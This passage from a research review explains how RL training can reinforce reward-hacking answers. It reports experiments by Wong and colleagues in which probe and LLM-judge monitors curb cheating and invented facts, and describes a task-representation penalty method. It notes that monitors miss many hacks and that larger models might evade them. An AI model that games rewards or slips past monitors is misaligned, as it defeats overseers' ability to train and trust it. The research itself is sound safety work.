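Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 15 answers to a hard problem fail and earn 0.5 each, while one cheats and earns 3.5. The cheating answer has an advantage of about 3.9. If the problem is easier and eight of the other answers solve it honestly, nine answers earn 3.5, and each has an advantage of only about 0.9. Training then reinforces the cheating answer less than a quarter as strongly, and reinforces each honest solution by the same amount.

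Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together in the other two tasks. They made the monitors more sensitive and the problems easier, used a stronger judge, and discarded answers that the probe flagged instead of penalising them. The table shows how much cheating changed compared with having no monitor.

| Task and monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | No reduction | −22.4 points |
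| Medical, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance by about one percentage point, and the judge did not lower it. In the biography task, only the judge fully suppressed the invented facts. The probe had caught 68% of the examples it trained on, but only about 30% of the invented facts that emerged during reinforcement learning.

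Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented cheating without reducing performance, though their medical judge looks like an exception. They also conclude that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment. The evidence supports this, but the comparison gave closing the loophole an advantage, because they knew exactly what the loophole was. In a large company's training tasks, loopholes are likely to be varied and hard to describe, and developers can't close those they haven't noticed. The experiments also used one small model that answered without writing out its reasoning, so a larger model might find subtler ways past a monitor.

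*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* proposes a way to reduce cheating without a monitor or any change to the reward or environment. During training, it penalises the model when its predictions of the words in the task description differ from those of a reference copy, but leaves its answers free to change. The idea is that a model learns to cheat partly by coming to represent the task differently. In three tasks where ordinary training produced cheating rates of up to 100%, this method kept the rate below 3%, and the models solved the real tasks at least as well. Because it doesn't require fixing specific loopholes, it could be useful against ones that nobody has found yet. It would not stop a model from damaging a real computer on its first attempt.
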